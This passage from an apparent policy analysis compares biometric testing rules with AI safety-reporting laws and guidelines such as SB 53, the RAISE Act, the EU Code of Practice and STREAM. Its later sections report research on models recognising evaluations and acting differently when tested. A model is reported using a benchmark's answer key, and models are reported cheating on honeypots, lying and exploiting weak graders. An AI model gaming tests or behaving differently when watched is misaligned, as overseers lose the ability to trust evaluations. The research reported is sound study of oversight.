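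IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC received no public comments on the settlement and approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy and allows it to claim accuracy or lack of bias only if competent and reliable testing supports the claim. The company must document the test dates, methods and results, the source and number of images and people, and any demographic information it collected. It must also keep information that contradicts the results. An AI reporting rule could usefully copy this last requirement.

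The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine for the original claims, but each later violation could cost up to $51,744. IntelliVision doesn't have to publish its tests, use an independent laboratory or follow ISO/IEC 19795. If it makes no claims about accuracy, it doesn't have to test. False statements can be punished under consumer protection law, but that law doesn't create a general duty to report.

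Such orders also depend on the government of the day. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, concluding that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) calls it uncommon for the FTC to do this without a petition, and links the decision to a White House instruction to review all the agency's orders. The decision doesn't imply that the FTC will also set aside IntelliVision's order, because the FTC objected to penalising Rytr for the possible misuse of its service, whereas IntelliVision's case was about false claims.

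### Washington State's access for outside testers

Under Washington State's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition services, state and local agencies must require suppliers to provide a programming interface, or some other technical means, for independent tests of accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. If a test finds material unfair differences, the supplier has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. Agencies must also publish an accountability report that includes information on a service's false matches.

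Under this law, an outsider can test a product without waiting for the supplier to choose a laboratory. But access doesn't ensure that anyone runs a test, since a good one needs people, images and money. The law also doesn't define how large a difference must be to count as material. An AI law that gave researchers access to models would have the same problems, and would probably need to fund some of the tests.

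### Why these rules worked, and how companies can get around them

The biometric rules were workable largely because testers had settled the hard technical questions first. By the time NIST required a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, they had agreed on what that rate meant and how to measure it. Laboratories already knew how to run the tests, and most vendors can afford to test with 25 to 245 volunteers. If a law demands "adequate safety testing" from AI developers before testers have agreed on comparable measures, it will mostly lead to disputes over what counts as adequate.

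Public rankings make it easy for vendors to cite results selectively. NIST tests algorithms on several kinds of photograph, so a vendor can advertise only its best category. It can also keep quoting an old ranking after better products have overtaken its own, or quote the result of an algorithm it doesn't sell. Anyone who advertises a test result should have to give the date, the exact product tested and a link to the complete results. AI developers can be even more selective, because they have far more benchmarks to choose from.

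The standards are also hard for the public to use because ISO sells them. A citizen who wants to know what a test "conformant to ISO/IEC 19795-1" involves has to buy the document. NIST and FIDO publish their own rules for free. If a government makes an AI testing standard compulsory, it should pay to make the text free to the public.

### Choices for an AI reporting scheme

NIST places the duty on the service that uses the matcher, and FIDO places it on the vendor that wants a certificate. With AI, the developer is usually the only company that can test a model without its safeguards or train it further for a test. A company that builds a product on the model controls the tools and instructions it adds. The developer should therefore report on the model, and the product company should report any changes it makes that could affect safety. Tying the duty to government contracts would be the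 easiest way to start, but it would miss developers with no government customers, including many that release their model weights publicly.

Accredited laboratories are a good model for the testing itself, if enough exist. Until there are enough, developers could run most tests themselves while an outside evaluator repeats a sample, including some tests the developer didn't expect. The regulator should choose that evaluator, even if the developer pays, because an evaluator that wants the developer's repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

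An assessor with a checklist can confirm whether a report includes the model version, settings, number of trials and failures, but checking whether the results are right requires technical skill and access to the model. FIDO's practice of approving the test plan in advance would help with both tasks, because a developer could not drop a test without being noticed after seeing a bad result.

Regulators should penalize developers for missing or false reports, but not for honestly reporting a poor result. If a developer fails to report, the regulator could announce this publicly and block further releases until the developer reports. A developer that files a false report should face a fine larger than what it gained from an earlier release, and $51,744 would mean little to a large AI company. A poor result may justify restrictions on the model, but if disclosing it brought an extra penalty,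 the safest course for the company would be to run weak tests that find nothing.

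## What AI reporting laws and guidelines require now

Lawmakers have begun to require reporting on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, before testers have agreed on their measures, whereas in biometrics that agreement came first. California already requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the EU also has binding rules. Most of the detail that would make the reports comparable is in voluntary guidelines.

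### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, if not earlier. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists the contents. Every developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarise:

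- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its own safety framework

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A developer can include all this in an ordinary model report.

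These duties leave developers a lot of discretion over what to disclose. A company could arguably summarize an assessment and its result in two sentences, stating that it tested its model for biological risk and that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. It wouldn't have to give the number of questions, the model version or the elicitation method. The legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in their findings, but they set no standard format, and they encouraged developers to follow best practice in their disclosures without requiring it.

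SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests either. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and incorporates national and international standards. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. This gives companies' promises legal force, but it also gives them a reason to draft vaguely, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise of four weeks of expert red-teaming before each release.

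Developers often use a powerful model internally for some time before they release it, so California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

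A developer may redact its public report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are close to good practice for withheld test data, although "trade secrets" could cover almost any detail of how a company tests its models.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish but can't be fined under it. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Unlike the FTC's order against IntelliVision, this rule doesn't require a company to back each claim with competent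 testing.

A California State Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, aligned the act with California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's list of report contents almost word for word, so it is no more specific about evaluations than California's law.

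The two laws differ mainly in their procedures:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public report | At release or earlier | At release or earlier |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office accepts |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred |
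| Registration | None | A statement renewed at least every two years, and a share of the running costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Its Department of Financial Services opened the registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Registration won't reveal much about safety, because the fields listed in the act cover a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and none concerns testing. The Chip Dispatch article also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, as starting in 2027.

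Both laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fines would.

The most important difference could turn out to be the rulemaking power that the act gives the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine describes this power as broad. If it extends to the contents of the transparency report, the department could require developers to state the model version and the number of trials without a new act. NIST did something similar when it wrote ISO/IEC 19795 into its identity guidelines.

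### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the evaluation must include adversarial tests. The developer must also document its evaluation criteria, measures and results for the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

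The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the binding rules. Signatories send the AI Office a model report that describes the tests, scoring and elicitation, and compares scores with those of human experts where appropriate. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a developer from showing only its best examples, but if a grader marked one answer in ten wrongly, five random samples would contain none of these grading errors 59% of the time.

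An appendix to the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as a footnote in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out. This means the test must be sound on its own terms, its results must hold in real conditions, and another tester must be able to reproduce them.

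The EU regulator therefore receives far more detail than either US state, but signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's reports are public but may contain little detail.

### Voluntary commitments and bills in the United States

AI developers have no general legal duty at the federal level to publish safety results. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are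 not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. FIDO, by contrast, publishes its requirements and accredits laboratories before any vendor can hire one.

None of the three major AI proposals before Congress had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so the reports California and New York require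 would still matter.

### STREAM's checklist

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, could supply much of the missing detail for chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the report should explain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, which results would establish or rule out a concern, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring, and how well graders agree |
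| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the techniques used to bring out the model's ability |
| Model performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How human experts scored, or why that comparison isn't suitable |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about it |

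The last group has no counterpart in Part 1 of ISO/IEC 19795. A biometric report can stop at the error rates because the buyer decides which rates are acceptable. An AI developer usually interprets its own results, so readers need to know how it got from a score to a decision. STREAM's criteria also include how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, since a company that received its final scores the night before a launch could have learned very little from them in time.

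For details too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend attestation, in which the developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the model report. This lets outsiders confirm that the missing details exist and are adequate, whereas SB 53 only requires the developer to justify the redaction.

A law that adopted STREAM would share two of its limits. STREAM excludes red-teaming and uplift studies, although McCaslin and colleagues think it could be extended fairly easily to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. It also measures the quality of the report rather than the test, so a developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a poor test.

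### Government guidelines and technical standards

NIST's draft guidelines on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, cover a wider range of subjects. Their three parts deal with choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft concentrates on what models can do, and Princeton University researchers urged NIST to treat reliability, meaning whether a model performs consistently, as a separate objective.

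The international network finished its best-practice guidance in July 2026. AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. It helps outside evaluators run existing automated tests, and includes a rule that evaluators should check an AI grader's marks against human judgments on a representative sample.

However, it covers only some capability tests. It leaves out red-teaming and other safeguard tests, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, expert assessments, uplift studies and the interpretation of results.

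NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a first draft about uplift studies published on 24 November 2026. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its AEF-1 standard, such as independence from the developer and enough access to the model. These conditions correspond to the biometric rules for laboratories rather than those for reports.

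Formal standards are at an earlier stage. In 2025 NIST outlined a draft on AI testing that it planned to hand over to ISO/IEC. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft Standard* describes a high-level framework that avoids prescribing particular methods, because the methods are changing so quickly. The Frontier Model Forum wanted more. In Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), it asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, since some of the relevant practices don't apply to narrower systems. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

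A more recent NIST draft allows even more flexibility. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method, called the TEVV-Athlon, which each organisation uses to build an assessment for its own aims. This makes sense for a hospital choosing a model for its own records, but it would be a poor basis for public reporting, where readers want to compare developers.

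The EU's AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance until there is a harmonised European standard they can follow instead. European standards bodies have worked mainly on the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, so these developers will probably depend on the Code for some time.

### What developers report in practice

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately. All three researchers then discussed the grades and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They also gave each company's safety team a chance to object.

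Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so only 23 are counted. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of the 16 were fully met for at least one test. No report met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would overturn the conclusion.

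Individual tests did much worse than this combined best practice. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

An omitted detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models. OpenAI did state which format it used, but readers also needed to know that the format affected the comparison.

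Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, which showed that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. This comparison makes the results look much more serious, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or detailed plans. The test was also small. If a model answers about half of the questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about nine percentage points.

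All three researchers had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying. The developers had published their reports before it existed, so the study shows early practice rather than a failure to comply. It covers three of the most detailed reports of the time. Some companies published too little about their chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison, so the average report was probably worse. Newer reports may well be better.

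Reuel and colleagues took a much broader but shallower view. For *Evaluation Cards*, they drew up a list of fields from 52 papers on evaluation practice, then checked published results and documentation for 635 benchmarks against it. Besides the missing test settings, they found three gaps:

- The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, which is equivalent to three of 28 fields.
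- For tests of agents, every result lacked a description of the agent's plan and limits.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

The first figure partly reflects the method. Automatically generated cards supplied much of the descriptive information, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The median benchmark therefore had none, and its documentation may exist in a paper that the software did not read.

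The third gap is harder to dismiss. Reuel and colleagues could compare organisations in only a few cases, because for most results, only the organisation that reported them has published a score. Where they could compare, scores differed by more than the study's 5% limit in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences could be chance, because the limit doesn't account for the size of the test.

### The laws compared with ISO/IEC 19795-1

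The table compares the two state laws and STREAM with the main contents of a biometric report. The first column lists those contents, with the nearest AI equivalent of each in brackets. "Absent" means that the law or checklist doesn't name the field. The table leaves out the time between enrolment and recognition, which has no AI equivalent.

| Field in ISO/IEC 19795-1 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | STREAM |
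|---|---|---|
| System tested (exact model version) | Partly required: the model and its release date | Recommended |
| Test organisation, place and date | Partly required: the extent of outside involvement | Absent |
| Type of evaluation (question format and scoring) | Absent | Recommended |
| Size (questions and runs) | Absent | Recommended |
| Test subjects and recruitment (questions and their origin) | Absent | Partly recommended: an example question |
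| Test environment (elicitation) | Absent | Recommended |
| Thresholds (safeguard settings) | Absent | Partly recommended: which safeguards were active |
| Control of other factors | Absent | Recommended: results under other conditions |
| Procedures and excluded cases | Absent | Partly recommended: grading and quality control |
| Error rates (scores) | Required as a summary | Recommended |
| Uncertainty (optional in ISO/IEC) | Absent | Recommended |
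| Departures from the guidelines (optional in ISO/IEC) | Absent | Recommended: changes to a benchmark's usual method |

STREAM covers most of the ISO/IEC list and is stricter than the list about uncertainty. It has no criterion for the test date, although AI results can quickly go out of date. The EU's Code falls between the state laws and STREAM in how much detail it requires. Its signatories describe scoring and elicitation, and they would struggle to show that their results are reproducible without also giving the number of questions and runs.

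The state laws contain one kind of threshold, because they require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides that a model's abilities are dangerous. This threshold is a pass mark for the model, whereas the thresholds in a biometric report are settings of the system being tested.

### Should detailed fields become law now?

The main objection is that the science isn't ready. NIST gave this reason for avoiding specific methods in its 2025 outline, and the virology test shows how a detailed law could go wrong. If a law passed in early 2025 had required every developer to report scores on the single-answer version, the reported scores would soon have made o3 look no better than o1, and amending the law might have taken years.

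But the objection applies to laws that prescribe a test or a pass mark, and is much weaker against a duty to describe what the tester did. A rule requiring developers to state the answer format, the number of questions and the model version would have worked equally well for both versions of the virology test, and would still work when another test replaces them.

Most of these facts are also easy to collect. A tester has to choose a token limit to run a test, and the software usually records it. Developers that published scores without these settings almost certainly knew most of them. Lawmakers don't need to wait for better science before requiring companies to publish what they already know.

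Form-filling is a more serious worry. Reuel and colleagues note that people haven't widely adopted documentation tools they must fill in by hand, partly because the work duplicates what is already in a model report. A legal duty would solve the adoption problem but not the duplication, and a company could answer every question with a bland sentence approved by its lawyers. A regulator could reduce both problems by asking for a machine-readable file of numbers and settings taken directly from the test software, and for written answers only on matters such as interpretation. STREAM's three-page template is short enough for this.

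A form filled out honestly and completely can still describe a weak test. It would still help, because a reader who sees that a conclusion rests on 33 questions and one run can discount it. But somebody has to read the forms and have the power to act on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". That is a good argument for adding performance limits or independent tests, but the reports should still be specific, since regulators would need detailed results to set or enforce any limit.

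On balance, the case for requiring a short list of descriptive fields now is stronger than the case for waiting. The law itself should set the duty to report and leave the list to regulations, which an agency can revise every year. Developers should be able to answer "unknown" or "not applicable" with a reason, as ISO/IEC allows for failure rates, so that they don't have to give meaningless answers about a red-teaming exercise in fields designed for benchmarks. It makes sense to start with benchmarks because STREAM already defines their fields in detail. For safeguard and agent tests, a regulator could begin with the version, date, number of attempts and result, and add more once testers have tried out the fields in practice.

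## Where AI evaluation differs from a fixed recognition task

A completed reporting form helps readers most when the test behind it has a clear question and a known answer. Face recognition has both, and its error rates are easy to interpret for four reasons:

- There is one question to settle: do these two samples come from the same person?
- The tester knows the right answer, apart from labelling mistakes.
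- Once the system has two usable samples, it can make only two kinds of error, a false match or a false non-match.
- The task is the same for every product and every year. NIST could run a matcher from 2019 and one from 2026 on the same photographs and compare the results directly.

Two AI evaluations show how far these properties carry over. One is SecureBio's virology test, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 44% when it had to identify every correct answer. The other is a kind of agent safety test that OpenAI uses. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) describes such tests as long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do.

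| | Face matching | Virology test | Agent safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | Same person or not | Many questions, which together stand for one ability | Did the agent respond acceptably? |
| Known answer | Yes, from the label | Yes, if the experts' key is right | Often a grader's judgement |
| Kinds of error | Two | One, a wrong answer | Many, from needless stopping to serious damage |
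| Same task over the years | Yes | Until models answer nearly everything | Changes as agents gain tools and take on longer work |

The virology test is fairly similar to face matching, because the tester has an answer key and can ask every model the same questions. The agent test is much less similar. An agent can stop at a harmless warning or continue past a serious one, and these errors resemble the two biometric errors, but no label settles the right response to a warning. The best response might be to stop, ask the user or find a permitted workaround, and two competent graders could disagree about which is right.

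An agent's errors also vary in seriousness within a single job. The Princeton University researchers who commented on NIST's draft point out that, in an accuracy score, a result in the wrong format and a deleted company database each count as one failure. A false match can also be trivial or disastrous, but how serious it is depends mainly on where the operator has installed the matcher.

An AI agent can complete a task correctly and still break a safety rule. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks correctness and safety separately, with 53,100 runs by 12 models on 100 everyday tasks. Agents completed the task correctly in 26,151 runs, or 49%. The testers recorded 2,589 safety failures in those correct runs, about one for every ten. A report that gave only the success rate would have omitted these failures.

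### Does a high score mean a dangerous ability?

A face matcher performs the same task in a test as at an airport gate. The test result is still a proxy for performance at the gate, as Wayman and colleagues warned, because the lighting and the people differ. But a model that answers virology questions is performing a quite different task from the one that worries regulators, which is helping a person make a pathogen.

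Psychologists have long had this problem with traits they cannot observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its designers intended. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks and breaks it into several checks. Content validity, for instance, requires the tasks to cover all the important aspects of the ability. A written virology test would do badly on this check if it were used to measure the ability to make a weapon, because it leaves out obtaining materials and laboratory work.

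Researchers can run two of the other checks on scores they already have. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on benchmarks for the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and that the pattern of correlations should also separate different abilities (discriminant validity). Suppose that across 30 models, virology scores have a correlation of 0.9 with scores on another biology test and 0.4 with scores on an algebra test. The virology test then probably measures something specific to biology. If both correlations were 0.9, it might measure little more than general ability, and a regulator could learn almost as much about biological risk from the algebra test.

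Connecting the score to harm requires evidence of criterion validity, which neither check provides. Criterion validity usually means that a score predicts some outcome outside the test. For a dangerous-capability benchmark, that outcome is what people can do with the model's help.

Two models with the same score on a written test could differ in how much they help a novice complete a laboratory task. In an invented example, a novice has a 40% chance of choosing a workable plan and, given such a plan, a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work, so the overall chance of success is 2%. One model raises the first chance to 90%, which raises the overall chance to 4.5%. Another model does the same and also coaches the novice during the laboratory work, which raises the second chance to 20% and the overall chance to 18%.

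To find out how well benchmark scores predict real assistance, researchers would have to run uplift studies with several models and see whether people given the higher-scoring ones get further. A study of only one model can't show this. A limited search found no published study that makes this comparison for biology, so the strength of the link remains uncertain. A high score may overstate the danger, and a low one may miss kinds of help that the questions don't test.

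According to AISI's account of the international network's discussions, some outside evaluators start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm, but the network hasn't settled whether all evaluations should. Its members do agree that anyone who uses results to support a claim about real-world effects should explain the reasoning and the uncertainty. A biometric report has much less need of such an explanation, because it takes little inference to get from a false match in the test to a false match at the gate.

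### Can models tell when they are in a test?

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some behave differently when they detect one, whereas a face matcher compares two images the same way no matter who runs it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed each record to each model, asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and scored the record by the share of "test" verdicts. A model's accuracy was the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed models the newest did best.

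These figures measure an ability that the researchers prompted models to use, so they don't show how often a model thinks about tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) brings together some evidence that Anthropic has published on that question. Using a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in 16% of a test for destructive coding, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Part of this difference may come from comparing programming with ordinary chat. In a separate alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9% of records. A tester who only reads what a model writes will therefore probably miss some cases.

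A model can directly invalidate a capability test by recognizing it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that it was probably answering BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and had then found and used the answer key.

The effect on behaviour is harder to pin down, and the evidence conflicts:

- OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, altered models' reasoning experimentally. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested and fell when they inserted such thoughts.
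- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, and other work suggesting that knowledge of evaluations can make a model safer even if it never mentions one.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did.

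In OpenAI's own comparison, Hsu and Arnesen found, surprisingly, that all six models did worse in safety tests than when their agents made comparable decisions in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use. So an agent may fail a safety test partly because it has misunderstood what the tester wants, for example by treating a test of caution as a test of persistence.

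An experiment on a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a honeypot, a task that offers an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

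Fable 5.2 also had the lowest cheating rate on peralice's wider set of honeypots, averaging about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the benchmark showed a threefold difference in cheating between two models that behave similarly outside honeypots.

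### Why a complete report could still mislead

A developer could report those honeypot results accurately, with the exact model version, the prompts, the number of runs and a confidence interval, and readers would still get the wrong idea of how the model behaves for customers. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the model's behavior with customers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define an evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer wants to claim a rate of no more than 10% in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so the model exceeds the limit in use despite passing the test.

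They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. Suppose half the tasks in a test set look like tests and half look like real work. One model behaves safely on every task that looks like a test and on none of the others. A second model behaves safely on half the tasks of each kind. Both score 50%. A tester can tell them apart only by reporting the two kinds of task separately, as biometric testers do with demographic groups.

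That solution requires realistic tasks for comparison, which don't always exist. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some tasks, such as certain red-team scenarios, exist only as tests. They would classify claims about behaviour in use as undetermined for these tasks.

A reporting rule could also require developers to state how often a model showed signs of recognising the test. But Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that works well on one model may do little better than chance on another, and that using a fixed set for all models understated their ability by up to 0.08 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. A low figure could therefore mean that the model rarely spots tests or that the tester asked the wrong questions.

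*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models get better at recognising evaluations with each generation, which makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use, which is more useful than assuming its direction. Since the known gaps go in both directions, a regulator can't correct for them with a standard adjustment.

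### How quickly benchmarks age

A tester can make a biometric test harder by lowering the false match rate (FMR) at which matchers are compared. If most matchers have almost no false non-matches at an FMR of one in 10,000, the tester can compare them at one in a million, using the same stored scores. Labelling errors and the size of the test eventually limit how far the FMR can be lowered, but NIST has been testing face recognition since 1999 with essentially the same two error rates.

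A question set has no such setting. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the answer key is wrong on five of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95, and a slightly weaker one scores 93. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the test no longer separates the two models, and reanalyzing the stored answers won't help. Researchers call such a test saturated. In November 2025, *Measuring what Matters* described standard benchmarks as quickly becoming saturated. By 2026 AISI had the same problem with its cyber tests, on which two models succeeded at nearly all the longest tasks under a fairly tight token cap.

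Saturation is a bigger problem for showing that a model is safe than for showing that it is dangerous. A near-perfect score on a virology test clearly shows that a model has the knowledge tested, so the developer needs a harder test to argue that the model lacks a worrying ability. Comparisons with experts also become less informative as models improve. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises AISI's finding that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is well beyond PhD level. Once every new model beats the experts, an "above expert level" entry in a report no longer distinguishes one release from the next.

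New abilities can also make a sound test misleading even when no model has reached the top score. In early November 2026, peralice published evidence that models often kept cheating despite obvious signs that they were being tested. A tester could reasonably have concluded that honeypots didn't need disguising. Four days later, peralice posted results for Fable 5.2, which cheated about four-fifths less often when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

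Methods for measuring whether models recognize tests have also become outdated. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 method that used five questions chosen for their performance on GPT-4.1. They dropped one question because it assumed that real requests always come from people, which is wrong for automated systems such as a program that sorts email. They also added records from newer evaluations and from agents at work. A law that specified the 2025 questions would have needed an amendment within about a year.

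### Face recognition outside the laboratory

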